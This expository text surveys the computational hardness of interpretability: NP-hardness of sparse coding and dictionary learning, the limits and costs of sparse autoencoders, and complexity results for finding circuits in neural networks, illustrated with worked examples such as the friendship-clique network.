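Finding a code can take an enormous search even when the dictionary is known. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 directions out of 1,000. Linear regression quickly gives the best values for any one choice, but a computer that tried a billion choices per second would need more than eight million years to try them all for a single activation vector.

This problem is NP-hard. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, credit the result to Natarajan in 1995 and to Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda in 1997, who all used a reduction from a puzzle about covering a set with triples. Suppose an organiser wants to divide 30 people into ten teams of three, chosen from a list of 1,000 trios who get along. Each trio becomes a direction in a 30-dimensional space, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. The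 organiser then looks for a code with ten nonzero values that reproduces a vector of thirty 1s. Ten trios have 30 places, so they can include all 30 people only if nobody appears twice, and then every value in the code must be 1. A fast method for finding sparse codes would therefore also find the teams.

The code in this reduction contains only zeros and ones. Nguyen and colleagues use this to show that the problem remains NP-hard when feature values cannot be negative, a constraint that many interpretability methods impose.

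A small k does not help much either. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021), in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression*, prove that for k of at least 4, no algorithm can significantly improve on the roughly mᵏ steps of exhaustive search in the worst case. Their proof assumes that no algorithm is significantly faster than exhaustive search at finding the clique of k members with the lowest total weight in a weighted network.

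The trios are a difficult dictionary because many of them share members. If every direction has length 1, two trios that share one person have an overlap (inner product) of 1/3. Arora and colleagues describe a well-known guarantee that sparse optimisation recovers the true code exactly and quickly if no two directions overlap by more than 1/(2k), where k is the number of active features. For ten active features, the limit is 0.05. Random directions allow many more active features than this guarantee suggests. For dictionaries in general, though, *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (Çivril, 2017) gives evidence that no efficient method can tolerate overlaps much larger than the order of 1/k.

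### Two directions can be hard to find

Tillmann (2014) proved in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that finding the dictionary is hard, which does not follow from the hardness of finding codes alone. He first ruled out a trivial solution that reconstructs the activations perfectly with very sparse codes but explains nothing. If the dictionary may have as many directions as there are recorded activations, each activation can serve as its own direction, and every code then has a single nonzero value.

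With a smaller dictionary, the problem is NP-hard even when there are only as many directions as neurons and a perfect reconstruction exists. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Tillmann also shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee codes close to the sparsest possible. On some inputs, any fast algorithm will miss the sparsest by a factor that grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the number of neurons.

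Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015) proved in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* that the problem is still NP-hard with only two directions, one of which is active on each input. If the two directions were known, a computer could easily compare each activation vector with both and keep the better match. Without them, it has to decide which vectors belong together, and 300 vectors can be split into two groups in about 10⁹⁰ ways. In the proof, this choice amounts to dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that the largest possible fraction of pairs across the groups are joined by an edge.

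Collecting more activations does not remove this difficulty in the worst case. Copying every activation a thousand times, for example, would make the problem no easier. More data helps only if it contains new combinations of features.

### When recovery is provably fast

Several algorithms find the dictionary in polynomial time if the data come from a suitable one. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) gave an early guarantee, but it required a perfect reconstruction and exactly as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition. Arora and colleagues extended the guarantee to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

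The algorithm starts by comparing pairs of activation vectors. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, two activations with no active feature in common have a small inner product, so a large inner product means they share one. The algorithm links each pair that shares a feature and looks for large clusters. Each cluster contains the inputs on which one feature is active, so an input with ten active features belongs to ten clusters. Within a cluster, the activations vary most along the direction of the shared feature, which gives a first estimate of that direction. Repeated averaging then makes the estimate more accurate.

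The guarantee requires k to be no larger than about √n/log n, where n is the number of neurons. The nonzero values must average zero and must not be too close to zero. The chance that any three features are active together must also be at most a constant times what it would be if they were independent. Suppose three features in a language model are each active on one token (a word or part of a word) in 10,000, and half of those times all three are active together. They then occur together 50 million times as often as they would if they were independent, so the guarantee covers them only if the constant is at least 50 million.

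An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can still take very long. For a million features with ten active at a time, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues needs about 140 billion activations, ignoring constants. Its running time grows with the square of this number, so it would take about 2 × 10²⁶ steps on a layer of 10,000 neurons. They mention that there are many ways to speed it up.

Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) allows nearly as many active features as neurons, up to logarithmic factors, but its algorithm takes longer than polynomial time. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov, 2022) allows a similar number of active features in polynomial time. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) allows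 some combinations of features to be arbitrary instead of random. Nobody can confirm beforehand that a trained network meets any of these conditions, since most of them concern the features the researcher is trying to find.

### One cheap encoder for every input

Interpretability researchers mostly use a method without such guarantees. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary together with a quick way of computing codes. It has two parts:

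- encoder: x = ReLU(Wy + b)
- decoder: ŷ = Dx + c

Each row of W computes the value of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the reconstruction ŷ close to y while keeping the values in x small. Some versions use another rule to make x sparse. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

For a layer of 2,304 neurons and a dictionary of 73,728 features, the encoder needs about 170 million multiplications per input. FISTA, a standard iterative method for finding sparse codes, takes many steps per input, each with about twice as many multiplications. The SAE avoids this by learning W once, during training, and using it for every input. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones.

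O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap cannot be zero if there are more features than neurons and any two or more features can be active together. This holds even when the dictionary is good enough for sparse optimisation to recover every code exactly.

Suppose three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, and at most two are active at a time. No single encoder neuron can always give the correct value of feature 1. Its output would have to stay the same when feature 2 or feature 3 changed, so its weights would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions. The only such vector in the plane is the zero vector, and a neuron with zero weights gives the same output for every input. For example, a neuron whose weights are the unit vector along the first direction outputs 0.5 both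 when features 1 and 2 have the value 1 and when feature 1 alone has the value 0.5. A search can tell these cases apart by trying the three pairs of directions and keeping the one that reproduces the activation without negative values.

The theorem does not give a minimum size for the gap, and it covers every possible combination of up to k features. O'Neill and colleagues note that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that simple autoencoders can recover codes from particular kinds of data. An SAE might therefore have only a small gap on the combinations a network usually encounters.

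### More data rescued one method

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested how much the encoder matters. They made artificial activations for a layer of 47 neurons from 100 features, with ten features active at a time. They compared SAEs with classical dictionary learning, which alternated between using FISTA to find the code for each input and updating the dictionary. Their match score is the average correlation between the true features and their learned counterparts, so 1 means perfect recovery.

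Classical dictionary learning scored about 0.5 with too few examples and about 0.98 with 1,000. The SAEs did not improve with more data.

The encoders could have caused this, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced them with FISTA and kept the SAEs' dictionaries. The codes were not meaningfully better. But when FISTA had the true dictionary, it recovered the features almost perfectly. The amortisation gap was real, but the larger problem was that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions, which no way of computing codes could make up for.

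Classical dictionary learning also failed when there were more features. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones (1 would mean the same direction), and it did about as well as the SAEs. With 10,000, its match score fell to about 0.3, while FISTA with the true dictionary stayed at 0.95 or above. Finding the dictionary was much harder than using it, as in the theorem of Razaviyayn and colleagues.

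On real language models, the differences were small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and averaged the accuracy over eight text datasets. Classical dictionary learning reached 95.8%, an SAE 94.6%, and a probe on the raw activations 95.6%. These tests use categories that people have already named, so they cannot show whether a method has found the model's own features.

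### A perfect reconstruction from the wrong features

Sometimes the data do not contain enough information to determine the dictionary, however much computation a researcher uses. Suppose a layer represents "red" as (1, 0) and "circle" as (0, 1), but every object in the data is red, and some are circles. The activations are then (1, 0) and (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) reproduces them exactly with one active feature per input, while the true dictionary needs two for a red circle. The wrong dictionary, which has a feature for "red circle" and none for "circle", therefore scores better on the objective. More pictures of red objects would not help, but a single blue circle would reveal the mistake, because its activation is (0, 1), which the wrong dictionary can reproduce only with a negative value.

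A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it, apart from the order and scale of its directions. This requires inputs that are sparse and varied enough. Even then, SAE training has to find the best solution, and a different dictionary may score better on the SAE's objective. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in image models. An ordinary SAE encodes each image patch separately, so its objective doesn't reward using the same feature for all the patches of one object, and it often splits the object among several features. Adding a term that rewards similar codes for neighbouring patches improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. On a real image model, the resulting features matched concepts better but reproduced fine detail less accurately.

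In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct data well also find the correct features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers observe in practice, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

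When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Another SAE, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, although it explained about 67% of the variance. So an SAE can find a large dictionary in favourable conditions, but a small change in how it enforces sparsity can determine whether it does.

This was also a very crowded layer. Sparse optimisation needs about k log(m/k) neurons, ignoring an unstated constant factor, which comes to 101 here, and the layer had 100. For an SAE with 73,728 features, 160 of them active, on a Gemma layer of 2,304 neurons, the same formula gives about 980. If the model's own feature counts are close to the SAE's, the Gemma layer is less crowded than the artificial one, though real features also have correlations that the artificial data lacked.

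Nobody has the true dictionary for a real model, but researchers can compare SAEs with each other. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a finding by Bussmann and colleagues that larger SAEs learn some features that smaller ones missed, and also replace some of the smaller ones' features with several more specific versions. It is therefore unclear which dictionary, if any, contains the units that the model uses.

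### Thirty-four million features from one layer

SAEs can still find features that people can understand. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. An exhaustive search for the best 300 of 34 million features would have to check about 10¹⁶⁴³ combinations for each token, while the encoder computes its answer in one step.

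One feature responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others responded to deception, sarcasm or errors in code. When Templeton and colleagues changed a feature's value, the model's output often changed in a way that fitted their description of the feature.

Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete and write that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether it captures the model's computations. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. This left about 12 million live features, little more than four times the 2.7 million in the 4-million dictionary, although the largest dictionary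 was eight times the size. The researchers also found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries before they had features of their own.

### Would a larger dictionary explain the rest?

An SAE's residual is the part of an activation that it fails to reproduce. If the residual consists only of features that the SAE has not learned yet, a large enough dictionary should remove it. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs of different sizes that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. For layer 20 of the 9B model, they compared SAEs with about 60 active features and fitted the error as the sum of a constant and a power law that shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.

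They then trained a linear map to predict the residual from the original activation, and called the part it predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. As the dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error in the middle layers they studied stayed roughly constant.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part of the error. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and learned features that were harder to interpret, than SAEs trained on the linear part. Both parts still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. A better search for the codes with the same dictionary reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the amortisation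 gap explains little of it.

The floor is an extrapolation that assumes the trend continues for SAEs much larger than any in the comparison. It applies to SAEs with a fixed number of active features. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error but gave each explanation more parts. Whatever its cause, the residual also limits attribution graphs, which researchers build from learned features to trace how a model reaches an output.

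### Features with random directions

SAE researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect tests, since they cannot compare it with the true one. Korznikov and colleagues checked how informative these tests are by running them on SAEs that could not learn properly. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and built three controls. In the first, the feature directions were random and fixed. In the second, the directions could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

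In the automated interpretability test, one copy of a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description. Another copy uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate the feature. Half of them do, so random guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and Korznikov and colleagues report 0.87 for their controls. The control with a random encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

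The causal test measures whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. For example, a researcher replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its inhabitants as French speakers. The table shows scores on this test for BatchTopK SAEs and explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs, both on Gemma 2 2B.

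| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random fixed directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. This is clearest for automated interpretability, which checks only when a feature is active and not its direction, so an SAE with useless directions could pass.

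The control that matched the trained SAEs on the causal test was only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in directions learned during training. The control with completely random directions did markedly worse at both causal editing and reconstruction. So the causal test detects some of what training adds, even though Korznikov and colleagues find the random directions' score surprisingly high. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

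### The price of a dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. A Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 73,728 features has about 340 million weights in its encoder and decoder. At the same rate, training one such SAE for each of the model's 26 layers would take about 13 days on a single chip. Storing one layer's activations for all 500 million tokens would take about 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number.

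A laboratory can easily do this much computation, but the amount needed grows quickly with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With a billion features, the scale that Olah and colleagues worry about, and the same amount of data, training an SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B would take about 19 years on one A100. The SAE would have 4.6 trillion weights, well over a thousand times as many as Gemma 2 2B itself.

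The amount of data would have to grow too. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens appears only about 50 times in 500 million. Templeton and colleagues had to increase the number of features and training steps together to make the best use of a given amount of computation.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a complete set of SAEs limits research outside industry. Google DeepMind therefore released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. Engels and colleagues used these SAEs, and other researchers can also use them without paying to train their own. But a model with new weights needs new SAEs, or at least a check that the old ones still fit.

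## How hard is it to find the smallest circuit behind a behaviour?

A researcher with a list of a network's features still doesn't know which of them produce a particular output. Researchers hope that a small circuit often produces it, and they want an algorithm that finds that circuit. Ramaswamy's hardness proofs concerned abstract models of nervous systems, without the weights and activation functions of artificial networks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are built like the three-neuron example, with each layer of ReLU neurons feeding the next. They took about ten questions a researcher might ask about such a network and tried to determine which ones a fast algorithm can answer.

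### A circuit for a single input

The most basic of these is the sufficient circuit problem:

- given: a network M, one input x, and a size limit u
- wanted: a set C of at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as M does, or the answer that no such set exists

The neurons in C must connect the input to the output. All other neurons count as removed, which is equivalent to setting their activations to zero. The output neuron returns 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise. Without the size limit, the problem would be trivial because the whole network would always be a correct answer.

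A useful explanation should cover more than one input. If the problem is hard for a single input, it is also hard for longer lists, because a method that worked for any list would also work for a list of one.

### Turning friendships into neurons

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from the clique problem. Given a list of people and their friendships, they build a network that has a small enough working circuit exactly when k of the people are all friends with one another. It has four layers:

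1. One input neuron with bias 0 receives the input, which is 1, and passes it on.
2. Each person has a neuron with bias 0, which receives the input neuron's output.
3. Each friendship has a neuron with bias −1, which receives the outputs of the two friends' neurons. Like neuron B in the three-neuron network, it is active only if both are.
4. One output neuron with bias −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1) adds up the outputs of the friendship neurons.

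All these connections have weight 1. The output neuron's total is positive only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are active, which is the number of friendships in a clique of k people. The size limit is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2, which is just enough for the friendships, the people, and the input and output neurons.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev are all friends with one another, except for Ana and Dev. If we are looking for three mutual friends, k = 3, so the output neuron's bias is −2 and the size limit is 8. With four people and five friendships, the network has 11 neurons. On input 1, all five friendship neurons output 1, so the output neuron's total is 5 − 2 = 3 and the network outputs 1.

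Ana, Ben and Cleo are mutual friends. The neurons for these three people, the neurons for their three friendships, and the input and output neurons form a circuit of 8 neurons. Its total is 3 − 2 = 1, so it also outputs 1. Removing any one of the eight neurons stops the circuit from outputting 1.

Now suppose that Ben and Cleo stop being friends. The four remaining friendships form a ring, so no three people are all friends with one another. The network has one fewer neuron, but its smallest working circuit is larger, because the output neuron still needs three active friendship neurons and any three friendships in the ring involve all four people.

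| | Before Ben and Cleo fall out | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the network | 11 | 10 |
| Total at the output neuron | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Groups of three mutual friends | 2 | 0 |
| Smallest working circuit | 8 | 9 |
| Is there a circuit of at most 8? | yes | no |

The same reasoning works for any k. A working circuit needs at least k(k − 1)/2 active friendship neurons, and fewer than k people cannot have that many friendships among themselves. A working circuit within the size limit therefore includes exactly k people, all friends with one another.

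A computer can write down the network in one pass through the list of friendships. Searching for 300 mutual friends among a million people with 100 million friendships would require a network of about 101 million neurons and a circuit size limit of 45,152. A fast algorithm for finding circuits would therefore also find cliques (groups of mutual friends) quickly, and no algorithm can do that unless P equals NP.

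### A network that hides nothing

In this proof's network, every weight is 0 or 1 and every neuron has a simple meaning. In both examples, the network outputs 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 0. The only difficulty is deciding which neurons could be left out.

The same three researchers had published the construction a year earlier, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. The problem is NP-hard even when the searcher can see every weight and switch off any neuron.

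A researcher could instead replace the network with a smaller one that has new weights. This is easy in both examples, since a single neuron could copy the input to the output, but it does not reveal which of the original neurons mattered. It is also hard in general. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even when they have only one input.

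### Shallow networks and small circuits

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks. The friendship network has only two hidden layers, however many people it includes, so restricting the search to networks of that depth would still leave all the hard cases.

Other restrictions fail for the same reason. In a search for ten mutual friends among a million people, the network has one input neuron, one output neuron with a bias of −44, and no weight larger than 1. The circuit has 57 neurons, with at most 45 in any layer. None of these numbers depends on the number of people. An algorithm that was fast whenever all of them were small could therefore find a clique, or group of mutual friends, of any size k in a time that grew as the same power of the number of people, whatever the value of k. Finding cliques is W[1]-hard, so theorists believe no such algorithm exists.

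Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the sufficient circuit problem is W[1]-hard even when the depth, the weights, the biases, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the size of the circuit are all parameters at once. It therefore stays hard even when the solution is small, unlike the problem of employees who have quarrelled.

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the total number of neurons in the network. But the algorithm used to prove this tries every subset of neurons, which means 2³⁰⁰ runs for a network with 300 neurons.

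### Settling for a slightly larger circuit

A circuit with a few unnecessary neurons could still be a good explanation. Adolfi and colleagues therefore asked whether a fast algorithm could offer a weaker guarantee, and considered five kinds:

- The circuit has at most a fixed number of neurons more than the minimum, such as ten.
- The circuit comes as close to the minimum as the user wants, such as within 1%, though a closer match may take longer.
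- The algorithm is always fast and gives wrong answers for only a small number of problem instances.
- The algorithm makes random choices, is always fast, and is right with high probability.
- The algorithm makes random choices, is always right, and is fast with high probability.

They rule out all five for the sufficient circuit problem, assuming that P differs from NP or, for some of the last three, related conjectures that most theorists believe.

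The proof for the second kind uses the firm that sends employees on leave so that no two people who have quarrelled are both at work. In the proof's network, the circuit must keep two neurons for each quarrel, plus a neuron for at least one of the two people involved. If there are q quarrels and the shortest possible leave list has k names, the smallest circuit has 2q + k + 2 neurons.

Suppose nobody has quarrelled with more than four people. If the shortest leave list has k people, there are at most 4k quarrels, so the smallest circuit has at most 9k + 2 neurons. A circuit within 1% of the minimum size would then give a leave list within about 9% of the shortest. If P differs from NP, no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the shortest list, so none can get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit.

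This proof depends on the rule that circuits connect the input to the output. The employees' neurons all output 0 on this input, so if neurons could compute their outputs from their biases alone, a circuit could leave out all of the employees' neurons and still give the right answer.

A guarantee of at most ten extra neurons fails as well, because it would lead to a guarantee of the second kind. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 neurons or more, ten extra neurons add at most 1%. If it has fewer, trying every circuit with fewer than 1,000 neurons will find it in polynomial time, although the exponent is close to 1,000.

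The proof does not rule out a fast algorithm whose circuits are never more than, say, twice the minimum size. The result about wrong answers also does not rule out an algorithm that fails on 1% of possible networks. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with the length of their description, so 1% of them is far more than "a small number".

### Other questions about one input

A sufficient circuit shows which neurons are enough to produce an output. Researchers also want to know how to change the output, how to prevent it, and how much of the network could fail without affecting it. Adolfi and colleagues formalize each of these questions. The table shows the results for a single input, or for a given set of inputs if the question involves more than one.

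| Question | What the answer would let a researcher do | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: which u neurons are enough for the output? | Describe the behaviour briefly and run its mechanism in isolation | NP-complete |
| Ablation: which u neurons change the output when removed? | Find what the output currently depends on | NP-complete |
| Clamping: which u neurons change the output when fixed at a value r? | Steer the network | NP-complete |
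| Patching: which k activations, copied from input y, give other inputs y's output? | Steer or edit behaviour in context | NP-complete |
| Necessary circuit: which k neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | Disable a behaviour despite any backups | NP-hard, at most second level |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a region H? | Measure redundancy | coNP-complete |
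| Counting: how many sufficient circuits are there? | Judge whether a search is likely to come across one | #P-complete |
| Gnostic neurons: which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Locate and edit a concept | polynomial time |

Most of the hard problems stay hard even when the network is shallow and the set of neurons is small. In this setting, ablation, clamping and finding necessary circuits are W[1]-hard, and patching is W[2]-hard, which theorists believe is harder still. The proof for clamping uses a network with only one hidden layer.

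Guarantees about size are also weaker for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits than for sufficient circuits. For these four problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the minimum size, even a factor of 100. For necessary circuits, this result assumes that P differs from NP, and for the other three, it assumes that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

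### Removing, fixing and copying activations

It is easy to test whether one neuron matters by removing it and running the network again. The search becomes hard when several neurons can each do the same job, because removing any one of them changes nothing and only removing the right combination has an effect. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five to test.

Ablating a neuron can change the full network's output even when the behaviour doesn't require that neuron. Suppose an output neuron adds the contributions of three neurons, which are 1, 1 and −1, so it outputs 1. Removing the second neuron changes the output to 0. Removing the third as well restores the output to 1, because the first neuron is enough by itself.

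Removing a necessary circuit leaves no sufficient circuit intact, much like removing one of Ramaswamy's vital sets. Even for a single input, finding one means asking whether there exists a set of k neurons such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them, which is a "there exists" question followed by a "for all" question. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard and no harder than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but they do not settle where it falls between the two.

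Ablation is often criticised because zero is an arbitrary value that a neuron may never take in normal use. Patching avoids this problem, but choosing which activations to copy is no easier, as another network built from the four friends shows.

This network has 17 neurons. Each person has an input neuron, a second that copies it, a circle neuron that is active only if the copies for that person and all their friends are active, and a fourth that outputs the opposite of the circle neuron. The network outputs 1 only when every circle neuron is off. The output is 0 when all inputs are 1, and 1 when all inputs are 0.

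A researcher runs the network on the first input and patches in activations from the second, trying to change the output with as few patches as possible. Patching Ben's copy turns off the circle neurons of Ben and all of his friends. While Ben is friends with everyone, one patch is enough. After the quarrel with Cleo, Cleo's circle neuron stays on, and the researcher needs a second patch. In general, finding the fewest patches means finding the smallest group of people such that everyone else has a friend in the group. This is the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard.

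### Redundancy and concept neurons

Testing robustness means checking that the output stays the same when any k neurons are removed, whereas ablation means looking for a set of k neurons whose removal changes it. Robustness does have a useful parameter, which is the number of neurons in the region H that the researcher wants to test. A region of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can try them all even if the rest of the network is very large, but a region of 60 neurons has about 10¹⁸.

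Gnostic neurons are a version of what neuroscientists call grandmother cells, which respond to one particular person or concept. The task is to take one set of inputs that contain the concept and another set that do not, and find at least k neurons whose activation reaches a given threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. With 1,000 pictures that contain dogs and 1,000 that do not, this takes 2,000 runs of the network. If the network has 10,000 neurons, the computer then compares 20 million activations with the threshold, which is very little work.

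This search is fast because each neuron passes or fails independently of the others. Adolfi and colleagues add that it would stay fast if each neuron also had to affect the network's behaviour when a researcher intervened on it. But the search can find only concepts that have a dedicated neuron. If a feature is distributed across neurons, or shares its neurons with unrelated features, the search may correctly return no neuron.

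### How many circuits are there?

A search might often succeed if there were many good circuits, even if the smallest one is hard to find in general. Adolfi and colleagues therefore studied the problem of counting good circuits.

Before the quarrel, the network has 11 neurons, and 84 sets of eight include both the input and output neurons. Two of these sets work, one corresponding to Ana, Ben and Cleo and the other to Ben, Cleo and Dev. Each group of mutual friends gives exactly one circuit of the required size, so counting the circuits also counts the groups.

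Counting the sufficient circuits for a single input is #P-complete, and it remains intractable even when the network is shallow and the circuits are small. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to NP problems, and #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. They are at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including its second level.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A firm may want a leave list that keeps quarrelling people apart and has no unnecessary names. It can find one by sending everyone on leave, then considering them one at a time and calling back each person who doesn't quarrel with anyone already back. But counting all such lists is #P-complete, and Adolfi and colleagues use this to prove that counting minimal circuits is #P-complete too.

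A researcher may not need exact counts. If one subset in fifty works, testing a few hundred random subsets will almost certainly find some that work. Random tests are useless when working circuits are extremely rare, which is also when help with the search is most needed.

More redundancy makes it easier to find a circuit, but harder to interpret the one found. The circuit with Ana and the one with Dev are equally small and equally faithful, and neither is a better explanation than the other. The full network uses all five friendships.

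### Handing the search to a SAT solver

The sufficient circuit problem is NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it once, so the problem is NP-complete. A computer can therefore quickly translate any instance into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program for satisfiability problems, which are usually easy in practice.

For the friendship network, the formula would have one true-or-false variable for each neuron, which is true if the circuit keeps that neuron. Its conditions would be roughly these:

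- The circuit keeps the input and output neurons.
- A friendship counts only if the circuit keeps its neuron and those of both friends.
- At least three friendships count.
- The circuit keeps at most eight neurons.

Before the quarrel, a solver would return one of the two circuits. After it, the solver would prove that none exists, which trial and error could not do, however many attempts failed.

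The ablation, clamping and patching problems are also NP-complete, so the same approach applies. For robustness, the solver would look for a set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and the network is robust if no such set exists. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the circuit must match the network on every possible input, so theorists expect no such translation in that case.

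For a trained network the formula would be much larger. Removing one neuron changes the activations of later ones, so the formula would have to encode the arithmetic of every neuron bit by bit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers but do not try them on real networks.

### Minimal circuits and other open cases

A researcher who cannot find the smallest circuit might settle for a minimal one, from which nothing more can be removed. The obvious method is to remove neurons one at a time as long as the circuit still works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which this method can stop before the circuit is minimal.

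Their network has two on–off inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are on.

| Component | On when |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ is on |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ is on |
| v₄ and v₅ | exactly one input is on |
| v₆ | never |

The components v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ also gives x₂. Removing any one of the three breaks it, so the method would stop there. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ is minimal because neither component works alone, but it is still twice the size of the smallest circuit, which is v₁ alone.

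To confirm that a circuit is minimal, a researcher may have to test every combination of removals. A circuit of 57 neurons has about 10¹⁷ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can find a minimal circuit of any size, even for a single input. Quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one known neuron whose removal breaks them, are easy to find.

Removing components one at a time produces a minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. Monotonicity also gives another way to look for the smallest circuit. A set of components is blocking if removing it from the full network breaks the behaviour. With monotonicity, a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one component of every blocking set, so the smallest circuit is the smallest set that overlaps with all of them. Finding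 such a set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard in general, but a search can start with the small blocking sets and add others as needed.

Adolfi and colleagues also leave open how closely a fast algorithm could approximate the smallest circuit if the circuit it returns must be minimal. For robustness, they prove that no fast algorithm can always come within a fixed number of the largest k that the network survives, but they leave the broader question of approximation open.

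### From perceptrons to transformers

All these theorems are about MLPs. Current language models are transformers, which alternate MLP layers with attention layers that move information between tokens. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results are still relevant to the search for circuits of neurons in transformers, because transformers contain MLPs. A method guaranteed to work on any transformer would have to handle the hard cases in those layers.

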